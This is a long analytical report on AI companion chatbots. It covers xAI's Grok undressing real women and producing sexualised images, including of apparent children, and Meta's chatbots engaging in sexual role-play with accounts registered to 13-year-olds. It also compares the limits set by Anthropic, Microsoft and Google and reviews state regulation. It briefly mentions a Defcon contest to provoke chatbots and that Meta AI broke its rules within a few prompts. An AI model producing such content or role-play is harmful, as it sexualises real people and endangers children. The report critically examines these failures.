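In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image editor into X, letting anyone with an account alter other people's photographs. Interest soared on 31 December after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Users then had Grok "undress" large numbers of real women.

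The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, or more than 11,000 an hour. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Bloomberg's count in early January, cited by Common Sense Media, was nearly 6,700 an hour. The two counts may have covered different material, but both work out to well over 100,000 images a day.

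The image editor and Ani both came out of the same decision to relax the rules on sexual content, though they are separate products, and Ani is fictional while the women in the images were real. xAI had months of warning about the images. An employee who worked on the image generator told the Post that from spring 2025 he often saw requests to undress someone, and he estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. One user's complaint on X in June received more than 27 million views.

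As criticism grew, Musk posted about Grok's rising usage and its place at the top of the app charts. He said he wasn't aware of any "naked underage images", that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company would immediately fix any failures caused by "adversarial hacking". His denial was narrower than the accusation, since an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity. Blaming hackers was also unconvincing, because users had mostly asked Grok directly for what they wanted.

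xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026. About a week later, X announced that it would block revealing edits of real people in places where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the app, and Common Sense Media's testers managed it with a free account.

In the short run, the scandal brought Grok new users. Average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, and X's head of product said that engagement on X had reached a record, without mentioning the images. But monthly downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. Judged by January's figures alone, the image editor would have looked like a success, but by April few of the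 extra downloads remained and the company faced lawsuits and investigations.

### What has changed at xAI

After the scandal, xAI advertised for safety staff, including someone to build software that detects abuse and threats to children. Yet when Musk reorganised the company in February 2026, none of its four divisions was for safety. He told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

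Musk reportedly answered claims that he had dismantled the safety team by saying that safety was everyone's job, according to *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. This approach can work if every team has the time and authority to hold back its own product. If nobody has that authority, an engineer who wants to delay a launch is only slowing down a company that prizes speed.

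xAI's reporting of child abuse improved more clearly. In late 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, told the company that its reports lacked details that would help the police. xAI told Senator Chuck Grassley that by 10 January it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more information and rebuilt its reporting software. This is the company's own account, but the figure is specific enough that the centre could dispute it if it were wrong.

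In June 2026 WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the deepfakes WIRED had found. The same month, The Information reported that some xAI staff had objected to the company's reliance on adult content, according to Herald Corp. Even Grok's coding model received many requests for pornography, apparently because it was cheaper to use than the main model.

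Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that by June 2026 all of xAI's founders except Musk had left, as had more than 50 researchers and engineers after SpaceX's takeover in February. Some resigned and others lost their jobs, so the total doesn't show how many objected to sexual content. One of Field's two sources said that many colleagues were disillusioned by the sexual content, but both also complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals.

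The company's recent work is aimed more at offices. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) gives examples of software agents that draft emails, sort receipts and check a website for bugs. This may reflect a change of priorities, or only that such agents are now good enough to sell. It isn't evidence that the company has given up Ani.

### Zuckerberg and the boring chatbot

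Meta started out more cautiously than xAI. It sells advertising on services open to teenagers, and its early chatbots had strict limits on racy conversation. In 2023, hackers at the Defcon conference competed to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals' but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025).

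Meta responded by loosening its rules. It kept its ban on explicit content but made an exception for romantic role-play. Staff warned that this would give children access to sexual chatbots and adults access to sexualised child characters. The Journal attributes this account to people familiar with the episode.

In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg complained that managers were too slow to make the chatbots humanlike. He asked why the chatbots couldn't draw on users' profiles, send the first message or join a video call, as a friend would. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees. In January 2025 he told staff not to repeat Meta's mistake of dismissing short videos as not "social" enough.

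These remarks are the best available evidence of his reasons, though they come from other people's memories. He was less worried about a particular rival's companion than about missing the next big change in how people socialise. He had seen younger apps draw users away from Facebook, so refusing to build companions would also have seemed a serious risk to him.

Users were also pushing Meta toward companionship. Its product staff tried to get people to use its AI characters for holiday planning or homework help, but people still used them mainly for companionship.

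The Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta AI, the company's general assistant, took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta called the tests manipulative and said such use was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". But a Meta employee had written that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even with someone who claimed to be 13. Meta later blocked sexual role-play with its assistant for accounts registered to minors, but kept romantic role-play for adults.

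### The New Mexico documents

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over child safety and obtained internal emails and notes through discovery. The evidence about chatbots became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes it in detail.

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether that was what Meta wanted its products "to be known for".

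Zuckerberg agreed with part of this. According to a message from February 2024, he believed that companions shouldn't have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least, and that adults shouldn't have romances with underage characters. But according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise "choice and non-censorship". He also wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

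In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had refused, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange included a reference to work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the filing. The claim about parental controls is particularly indirect, because one employee was reporting what managers said Zuckerberg had decided. Managers who disliked the idea had an obvious reason to attribute the decision to him. The meeting summary is better evidence, because someone wrote it at the time for colleagues who had to act on it.

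Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even these documents show Zuckerberg ordering that younger users be kept from explicit chatbots and adults from creating underage characters for romance. He is right about the February message, but his reply doesn't address older teenagers or parental controls. The state may also have left out documents that help Meta.

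Meta also failed to enforce the limits that Stone cites. More than a year after the February message, the Journal found that Meta AI would still engage in sexual role-play with a 13-year-old's account, and that adults could talk to a sexualised schoolgirl character. Meta had either abandoned Zuckerberg's limits or failed to make them work. Enforcing a rule takes engineers, tests and someone who will delay a release when the tests fail, while loosening one takes only permission.

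### "Content Risk Standards"

Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the models. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules did prohibit describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

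Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexual role-play between adults and minors, and he admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples, not policy. But hypothetical examples can still do harm, because a contractor judging a chatbot's replies will naturally follow them.

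Meta's reviewers seem more likely to have knowingly accepted some romantic conversation with teenagers than to have all overlooked the passages. A mistake could slip into 200 pages, but according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The passages are also consistent with the employees' messages of March 2024 about romantic chatbots for under-18s.

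Earlier drafts would help settle this. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the rules and the names of those who approved them. Another senator, Markey (2025), asked how the examples got into the document. He also pointed out that in September 2023, before Meta released the companions, he had urged it to keep minors away from its chatbots. Meta declined to give Reuters the corrected rules, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced the deleted passages.

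Officials from 28 states had already written to Meta in May 2025 to ask whether it had removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Their letter relies on the Journal's reporting, so it isn't independent evidence that Meta removed them.

### Meta withdraws its characters from teenagers

Safety staff at Meta won one important argument over teenagers' access to companions. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers. In late 2024, after a long campaign in which staff enlisted senior executives, he agreed to block registered teen accounts from user-created characters. Meta denies that he resisted safeguards. But the company's own assistant, which could still engage in sexual role-play, remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

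In October 2025 Meta announced that it would give parents more control over their teenagers' use of AI characters, 19 months after employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected such controls. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters "completely until the updated version is ready", according to a representative quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The representative gave no date for restoring access. The suspension suggests that Meta's 2024 restriction was narrower than it sounded or hadn't worked.

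The suspension came about a week before New Mexico's documents became public and shortly before the trial. Meta had already promised the new controls, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the plan. In March a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, but the verdict was not about companions. In the interview *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case* (Hendrix, 2026), Torrez said the trial had included only "very limited" evidence about chatbots.

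### How the two companies compare

| | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hired | Two or three AI safety staff for most of 2025; recruiters asked candidates about explicit material | Senior specialists in child safety and policy, and a chief ethicist |
| What is measured | Seconds of conversation; Musk also publicised app rankings | Usage, which product leaders said they had balanced against "propriety" |
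| Who can stop a release | Apparently only Musk and a few managers | Zuckerberg; legal, policy and engineering staff approved the written rules |
| What happens to objections | X's staff struggled to find the right team; Kim says xAI fired him | Objections reached Zuckerberg, who accepted some and rejected others |

Meta appears to have a high tolerance for risk. Its safety specialists described the danger in writing, and their arguments reached the chief executive, who chose fewer restrictions than they had proposed. Hiring more specialists would probably have changed little unless they also had the power to delay a launch.

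Poor communication was part of the problem at xAI. The company had so few safety staff, and such unclear channels for warnings from X, that it may not have had a serious estimate of the risk when it released a product. Better staffing might have helped, but Musk's behaviour during the scandal suggests that it wouldn't have been enough. He was still celebrating Grok's growth after he knew about the images.

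The comparison is uneven because Meta's emails come from a court case, while most of the evidence about xAI comes from former employees, who are more likely than satisfied colleagues to talk to reporters. xAI may have held careful internal debates that nobody has leaked. Meta was also a much older and larger company, so one would expect it to have more specialists and more paperwork.

Both companies acted faster on complaints from outsiders than on those from staff. xAI restricted its image editor within days of a worldwide outcry, although X's staff had raised similar concerns before. Meta changed its chatbots after the Journal shared its test results, and changed its rules after Reuters asked about them. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the public rarely hears about problems that employees quietly fix. Even so, Meta's staff had warned their managers about sexual role-play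 with minors long before the Journal published anything.

### One person's control or competition

Both companies were following the wishes of an unusually powerful founder. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk is in charge of xAI. Such concentrated control removes other people's chances to say no. If four executives each have a 60% chance of approving a risky companion and judge independently, requiring all four to agree, instead of letting one decide, lowers the chance of launch from 60% to 13%. Real executives influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller.

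OpenAI was competing for the same users as xAI and Meta, and Altman had publicly promised erotica, but the company gave up the plan when investors thought the gain was too small. Competition alone therefore can't explain why the companies acted differently. Musk and Zuckerberg could overrule their staff more easily than Altman could, and they depended less on outside investors' approval.

The order of events is also hard to reconcile with a simple race. Meta made its exception for romantic role-play after the 2023 Defcon contest and well before xAI launched Ani in July 2025, so it can't have been copying Ani. Conger describes Meta as having shied away from sexual chatbots, but the Journal found in its tests that Meta already allowed sexual role-play. No document or witness has linked Ani to Meta's companions.

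Still, competition influenced what both men wanted. Zuckerberg was thinking of Snapchat and TikTok, and after a contest compared Meta's chatbot with its rivals' chatbots, he complained that the company was too cautious. Musk was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. A founder with the same control but no fear of falling behind might have left companions to smaller companies.

Founders can use their control to restrict companion products as well as to promote them. Zuckerberg used his both to approve and to reject limits for teenagers, and a founder who disliked companions could refuse to build them even if investors wanted them. Even a founder with control can't be sure that managers will follow instructions. Kim claims that Musk's safety directives were ignored, and Meta didn't enforce the limits its spokesman attributes to Zuckerberg.

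Concentrated control seems to explain better than rivalry why xAI and Meta went ahead over internal objections, though rivalry helps explain why their founders wanted companions at all. The case for control is limited because reporters and plaintiffs have good reason to trace decisions to founders as famous as Musk and Zuckerberg, and because two companies are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, xAI kept Ani while other large companies retreated from sexual AI, which could reflect Musk's preferences or the commercial appeal of a market his competitors were leaving.

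## Limits and refusals: Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

Musk and Zuckerberg wanted to build companions and had the power to launch them. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google could see the same demand, but each has stayed out of at least part of the market. Their reasons matter because a company that refuses on principle should keep refusing when companions become profitable, while one that refuses because it has better ways to make money may change its mind.

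### Four different refusals

A ban on erotica restricts what a chatbot can write, such as a sex scene in a novel, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from telling a user that it loves them. Banning romance stops the chatbot from acting as the user's partner, even if neither of them ever mentions sex. A company might reasonably allow erotic fiction and still refuse romance.

A company can also refuse to optimise its chatbot for time spent, which bars its staff from choosing one version over another because people talk to it for longer. The broadest refusal would cover every companion-like feature, including a face, a memory of the user's life, a personality designed to be liked, and unprompted messages.

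Anyone with an account can test the rules on erotica and romance by asking for a sex scene or declaring their love. But outsiders can't see which measure a company used to choose between two versions of a model, so they mostly have to take its word on whether time spent was a factor. A useful assistant probably can't avoid every companion-like feature, since the memory that helps it plan a family holiday also makes it a better companion.

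| | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Romance | Trains Claude to discourage it | Refuses, and uses software to detect flirting | Restricts it most clearly for minors |
| Optimising for time spent | Tells Claude not to encourage it, and has ruled out advertising | Says this isn't its aim | Has made no prominent promise |
| Companion-like features | Memory and a proactive agent, but no character | Memory, an animated character and "companion" marketing | Memory and custom personas |

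### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use Claude directly, developers who build products with it, and those developers' customers. The ban on sexually explicit content that Anthropic cited in its 2025 study of emotional conversations therefore also applied to any companion app built on Claude. Anthropic has revised the policy at least twice since that study. It announced one set of changes in *Usage policy update* (2025), and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The 2025 study is good evidence of Anthropic's position but not of the policy's current wording.

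Claude is for adults only. Anthropic asks people to confirm at sign-up that they are at least 18, and it said in December 2025 that it closes accounts when it establishes that the user is a minor. It was also developing software to detect subtler signs that a user is under 18. The age limit means Anthropic doesn't have to design a safe version for teenagers, but a 15-year-old who lies about their age and never mentions school may get the adult product, with no parental controls.

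That December, Anthropic also described its safeguards for people in crisis. When software detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a conversation, it shows the user a banner with sources of help. The banner may protect someone in immediate danger, but a person can become dependent on a chatbot over many months without writing anything that triggers it.

Anthropic addresses dependence more directly in Claude's Constitution, the document that guides how Anthropic trains the model. The constitution says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to use it more than is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a program may be happy never to learn how to write one. Claude may give emotional support to a person who relies on it, but it should also care whether they have other people to turn to.

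This rule is hard to apply. Claude may not know whether a user who talks to it every night also has close friends, or whether the user would approve of the habit on reflection. Anthropic has ruled out compulsion but still allows Claude to be friendly, and it compares the engagement it wants to the way people return to a trusted friend who is good for them.

### The promise not to sell advertising

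In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of conversations with Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* explains why with the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would look for the cause, such as stress or bad habits, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something.

Anthropic rejected even advertisements that appear beside the conversation and don't affect Claude's answers. It argued that such advertisements would give the company a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. This is the clearest public argument any of these companies has made against measuring success by engagement.

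The promise removes the most direct reward for increasing the time users spend with Claude, but subscriptions still give Anthropic a reason to want daily use. Anthropic does not explain which measures its product teams use to compare versions of Claude. It also allows for a change of policy, saying it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision.

### Claude's move towards consumers

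Anthropic built Claude mainly for businesses but now wants more consumers to use it. Since late 2025 it has had employees working on how Claude handles personal questions about health, travel and recipes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Is Making Claude Chatbot More Appealing to Consumers* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude gained access to health and fitness data in January 2026 for users who allowed it, and free users got a memory of past conversations in March. In November, some American subscribers could link their bank accounts. The notes list no companion character, avatar or separate voice app among the launches between late October 2025 and mid-November 2026. But an assistant with access to someone's sleep data, spending and past conversations already has much of the information a good companion would need.

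Some of Anthropic's design choices limit this. Since August 2026, Claude has kept topics such as health and beliefs out of its memory unless the user chooses to include them. In July, Anthropic introduced break reminders and quiet hours, but users have to switch them on. These may help people who already worry about their habits, but the most attached users seem the least likely to use them.

In October 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a "proactive" agent, meaning that it can act without waiting for each request. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, describes it as a work product. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, presents it as a response to two competitors. If he is right, Anthropic follows its rivals into new consumer products, but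 not into romantic ones.

Duet makes one companion-like feature more likely, although it isn't a companion product under the definition used here. A proactive agent has good reason to contact its user first, as Zuckerberg wanted Meta's companions to do. Such a message serves the user if it says that a report is ready, but mainly serves the company if it was sent because the user hasn't opened the app for a few days. Both kinds would use much the same technology, so whether Anthropic keeps to its refusal to pursue engagement will depend on what it allows to trigger a message.

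### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

This duty legally allows the directors to turn down a profitable companion but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for getting the balance wrong, so a user harmed by a companion could not rely on the duty. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, so the filing is a poor guide to how much Anthropic intends to sacrifice.

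After the sale, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders could complain about lost revenue, but they couldn't force Anthropic to launch a companion, so its leaders would find it hard to blame investors if they launched one.

### Microsoft's companion without romance

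Microsoft refuses romance and erotica but promotes its Copilot chatbot as a companion. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, explained this position to Kantrowitz in spring 2025 (*Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*). He said Microsoft would set Copilot apart from other companies' similar assistants through its personality and tone. He called his staff "personality engineers" and insisted that Copilot was an AI companion, "not a tool".

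Kantrowitz asked what would happen when people fell in love with Copilot. Suleyman replied that Microsoft had software to detect such conversations in real time, and that Copilot would politely but firmly push back. If a user flirts or says "I love you", Copilot should change the subject without making them feel judged. He said this was very rare but gave no figures.

Kantrowitz then asked whether Microsoft was willing to lose to companies that did offer deeper relationships. Suleyman said Microsoft would not build chatbots for such relationships, and that people could get most of the benefit from a supportive chatbot that listened to them complain about a boring day. He said this before xAI launched Ani, so he can't have been reacting to criticism of that character.

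He repeated the refusal on 23 October 2025, nine days after Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he told a conference (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*). He called the move towards "sexbot" avatars very dangerous and said other companies would build them.

On the same day, Microsoft introduced Mico, an optional animated character that responds to voice conversations with Copilot by changing colour and facial expression. Suleyman said at the launch that Microsoft wasn't trying to maximise engagement or screen time. Mico is a cheerful blob, not a simulated jealous girlfriend, but Microsoft gave Copilot a face because it thought some people would like it more with one. Suleyman had said in the spring interview that such characters completely transformed the experience for some users in early tests.

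That August, Suleyman had published an essay against "seemingly conscious" AI, meaning systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He feared that people would come to believe such systems could suffer, and would then campaign for their rights. He wanted companies to build AI that is useful to people but doesn't claim to have feelings such as shame or jealousy. xAI, by contrast, instructed Ani to be extremely jealous.

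His position is partly consistent, since a chatbot can be warm, remember a user's children and still say plainly that it is a machine. But in his essay he listed an empathetic personality and a long memory among the ingredients of seemingly conscious AI, and Microsoft promotes both in Copilot. He also told Kantrowitz that people would have "deep and meaningful lasting relationships" with their AI companions, and that a companion might come to feel like the family dog. Many people grieve deeply for a dog they never thought was human, so users could also become attached to a companion they know is a machine.

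Microsoft has refused to offer sexual companions, but it has entered the market for friendly ones. Copilot is a borderline case because Microsoft also sells it for many practical tasks. Still, Suleyman describes it as a "supportive hype man" who helps people feel less anxious, which is closer to marketing a companion product than OpenAI's usual description of ChatGPT is.

### Google and Character.AI

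In August 2024, Google rehired Character.AI's two founders and some of their researchers and bought a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, but it did not take over the companion app. The founders had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there. According to press reports, Google paid about $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal, roughly 84 times what a buyer offered for Character.AI's platform in December 2026.

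The deal gave Google the people and the technology but left the characters and their users with Character.AI. Google may have thought companions were too risky, or it may have wanted good researchers for Gemini and had no use for the app. Buying the whole company would also probably have attracted more attention from competition authorities. Even so, families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, and both companies later agreed to settle.

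Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out erotic content, but users can give Gemini a persona by creating a customised version, called a Gem. For minors, Google has safeguards meant to stop Gemini from acting as a companion or claiming to be human. It seems to leave adults more freedom to treat Gemini as a friend.

Unlike Anthropic, Google lets teenagers use its chatbot, Gemini, and in 2025 it began opening Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. This exposes far more young people to the chatbot, but it also lets Google apply special rules to users it knows are young. Anthropic's ban on minors protects the children it keeps out but may do less for those who get in anyway.

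### When users become attached anyway

Critics can object that these refusals don't address the problem, because people become attached to chatbots whether or not the company wants them to. Anthropic's researchers found that long coaching conversations with Claude sometimes turned into companionship. When Anthropic removed two older models in January 2026, it directed users to a help page on adapting to "new model personas", so it evidently expects some people to care about a model's personality as well as its abilities.

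Anthropic's reply relies partly on its finding that people who discussed emotional matters in those conversations tended to sound more positive as they went on. Miles McCain, an Anthropic researcher, told Axios (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*) that this didn't prove lasting benefits but that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring". However, the researchers didn't follow individuals over time, so they couldn't detect whether someone who left every conversation feeling better was also seeing less of their friends each month.

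Suleyman makes the stronger claim that people use Copilot to get their frustrations out and then "show up as their best self" with family and friends. His evidence is mostly what users tell him, including in a weekly interview with a heavy user. He described a 67-year-old woman who phoned Copilot for help repainting her front door, then called again from the shop because she had forgotten which paint to buy. The story shows that such an assistant can be useful, but heavy users who agree to talk to the head of the product are likely to be happy ones, and someone who had stopped seeing their friends might not mention it.

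Both companies could give a better answer, which is that their rules won't prevent attachment but should make it easier for attached users to leave. Ani swore at Carlos for trying to end their romance. Copilot is supposed to steer users away from romance at the first sign of flirting, and Claude is supposed to care whether they have anyone else to talk to.

The rules could also hurt some people. A lonely user who confides in a chatbot may feel rejected when told to find a human friend, especially if they have already tried. The British trial found no measurable harm to the average person from warmer chatbots, so a company that discouraged all warmth would give up something people enjoy for an uncertain benefit. The case for refusing romance is stronger, but the evidence for it comes more from individual stories and what some companies have done with romantic characters than from controlled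 trials.

### Is it principle or convenience?

Anthropic and Microsoft may be refusing to build companion products because they don't need them. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Press reports in 2025 said about 80% of its revenue came from businesses.

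If that share still holds, businesses would bring in about $54 billion a year. A million companion subscribers would bring in $360 million, less than 1% of that. Anthropic would be worse off if a scandal drove away business customers who accounted for one dollar in every 150 that businesses spend. In the game described earlier, c would then be larger than the gain from entering, so even a company with no principles would stay out.

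Financial pressure does little to change this. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. A full year of payments from those million subscribers would have covered about a week of that spending.

Anthropic's consumer business is still large. If a fifth of revenue comes from individuals, they would pay about $14 billion a year. That is three times the company's total revenue in 2025, which was $4.6 billion according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Anthropic would lose substantial revenue if many of those users left for a rival with a more affectionate chatbot. So far there is little sign that they are leaving, and Anthropic has grown while refusing to offer companions. It confirmed that paid Claude subscriptions more than doubled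 in 2026, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic Pushes Claude Beyond the Office as Consumer AI Race Intensifies*.

Refusals can even help sales. JBizNews lists Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which criticised plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, among the reasons for the company's growth. A promise that attracts customers may be sincere, but a cynical company would make it too, so outsiders can infer little about motive from it.

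A company's refusal to build companions would be much stronger evidence of principle if its consumer growth depended on them. The evidence would be almost as strong if the company forecast internally that a companion would be profitable and then decided not to build it. It would also be stronger if the company made its refusal hard to reverse, for example by writing it into long-term contracts, or applied it to the businesses it invests in as well as to its own products.

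Microsoft does badly on that last point. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it stood to gain if ChatGPT's erotica made money, even as Suleyman called such products dangerous. An investor doesn't control all of a company's decisions, and by then the two companies were becoming less close. Still, Microsoft could protect Copilot's reputation with business customers while owning part of a company that planned to sell the erotica Microsoft refused to offer.

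The timing is more favourable to Microsoft. Copilot is much less popular with consumers than ChatGPT, so Microsoft was in a similar position to xAI, and Suleyman had already decided to make Copilot stand out through its personality. A company that cared only about winning consumers might well have tried romance. His refusal is therefore some evidence of principle, though Microsoft's sales of office software and cloud computing to cautious employers could also explain it.

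Google's refusal is the hardest to interpret because its advertising revenue can pay for Gemini without a companion, and it has explained its reasons less fully than Anthropic or Microsoft. Google has been cautious about chatbot personalities since at least 2021, well before companions became a large business. This suggests that its refusal reflects concern for its reputation as much as the profitability of companions.

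The best evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial harm for a principle comes from a dispute unrelated to companions. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The company warns investors that customers may delay purchases or avoid it altogether.

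That refusal threatened the business and government sales that Anthropic depends on, while its refusal to build companions protects them. But in the same month Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so its record under pressure is mixed. Neither decision shows what Anthropic would do if a rival's companion stopped Claude from gaining subscribers.

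## Liability and regulation as a counterweight

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google can drop their refusals to offer romantic companions at any time. A law against offering them would bind these companies and their less cautious rivals.

In the two-company game described earlier, each company earns 6 if both stay out. When entry costs only 1, both enter and end up with 5. If a new law adds an expected penalty of 1.5, entry costs 2.5, which is more than the 2 units a lone entrant can win. Both companies then stay out, so each earns 6 instead of 5 and neither pays a fine.

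This only works if enforcement is likely and the law covers both companies. If a company thinks regulators will catch it one time in ten, the fine must be 15 units to add 1.5 to its expected cost. If the law covers only A, B enters and earns 7, while A earns 4.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that, according to a sponsor, New York's latest chatbot law faced significant opposition from tech and business groups. These groups may have thought the rules would harm useful assistants, or that companion features bring in new customers rather than only drawing them from competitors.

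Regulation and lawsuits can also force companies to reveal what they know. Much of the public evidence about Zuckerberg's role in Meta's decisions came from documents that New Mexico obtained in court.

### Before release or after harm

Lawmakers can require companies to test a product before release, or let people sue after it harms them. A duty to test applies before anyone is harmed, but lawmakers have to know roughly what the tests should look for. Liability can cover harms that nobody foresaw, but the victim usually has to prove that the product caused the injury. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide, which often has several causes.

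Plaintiffs also can't collect more than a company has. Character.AI is already in bankruptcy, so a family with a large new claim against it might recover little. Lawsuits are therefore a greater threat to a rich frontier lab than to a small companion app.

### California and New York

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Technology Law's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, as Contra Costa News (2025) reported. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. These duties would not stop a company from offering a jealous romantic character to adults.

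California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 but signed a tougher law in September 2026. Chatbot developers will have to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law also limits chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Audits could fill an important gap because OpenAI currently chooses the prompts and graders for its own tests of emotional reliance.

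The first of New York's two laws on AI companions has been in force since 5 November 2025 and requires companies to direct suicidal users to crisis services and interrupt long sessions with notices, according to the local broadcaster Flack Broadcasting. The state's attorney general enforces it, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

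Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that a company may not offer to minors, or to anyone whose age it hasn't checked. With these users, the chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter them, offer personal opinions or encourage secrecy. The law also prohibits sexually explicit material and replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety rules. The ban on such replies may be hard to enforce, because a prosecutor would probably need internal documents to show why a chatbot kept someone talking.

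New York's law bans any reply to a teenager that implies a personal relationship, even if the teenager raised the subject. This is stricter than OpenAI's own rule for teenagers, which tells ChatGPT to take extra care not to "initiate" talk of friendship.

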